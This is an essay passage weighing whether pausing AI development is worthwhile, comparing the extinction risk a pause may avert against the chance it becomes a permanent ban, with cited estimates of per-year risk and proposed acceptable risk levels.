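*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that reducing the risk of extinction can justify delaying AI, even for people who want to develop it quickly so that humanity can spread through space. They suggest that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, but extinction could mean losing every galaxy it might have reached. If a billion galaxies were within reach, a one-year delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that, counting future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction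 less likely.

But this calculation assumes that the delay will end. Let V be the value of humanity's long-term future, a the amount by which a pause lowers the chance of extinction from AI, and b the amount by which it raises the chance of losing that future in some other way. Leaving aside ordinary costs, which are tiny beside V, the pause is worthwhile if

aV > bV

The value of the future counts equally on both sides of the comparison, so its size is no reason to prefer either one. The decision depends on whether a pause would lower the chance of extinction by more than the chance that it becomes a permanent ban and forfeits that whole future. If the chance of such a ban is 1%, the pause has to lower the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point.

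*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that another year of alignment research might reduce the existential risk from AI by about 1%, while other dangers that build up steadily add only about 0.003% a year. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years and add only about 3%. But other new technologies might be as dangerous as AI. If their danger is greater than AI's or growing, getting superintelligence sooner could lower the total risk. All of these figures are rough guesses, and another year would reduce AI risk by less than 1% if safety research got stuck.

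Proposed levels of acceptable risk differ just as widely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for reducing existential risk to a negligible level, such as 0.001% per century. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such figure very speculative. It also suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so the risk a developer is willing to take is a poor guide to what humanity should accept.

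Because a later generation can lift a ban, whereas extinction is permanent, b is probably small for a short pause with a fixed end date. This is less certain for an indefinite worldwide ban, because the institutions needed to enforce it might also be able to stop anyone from ending it.
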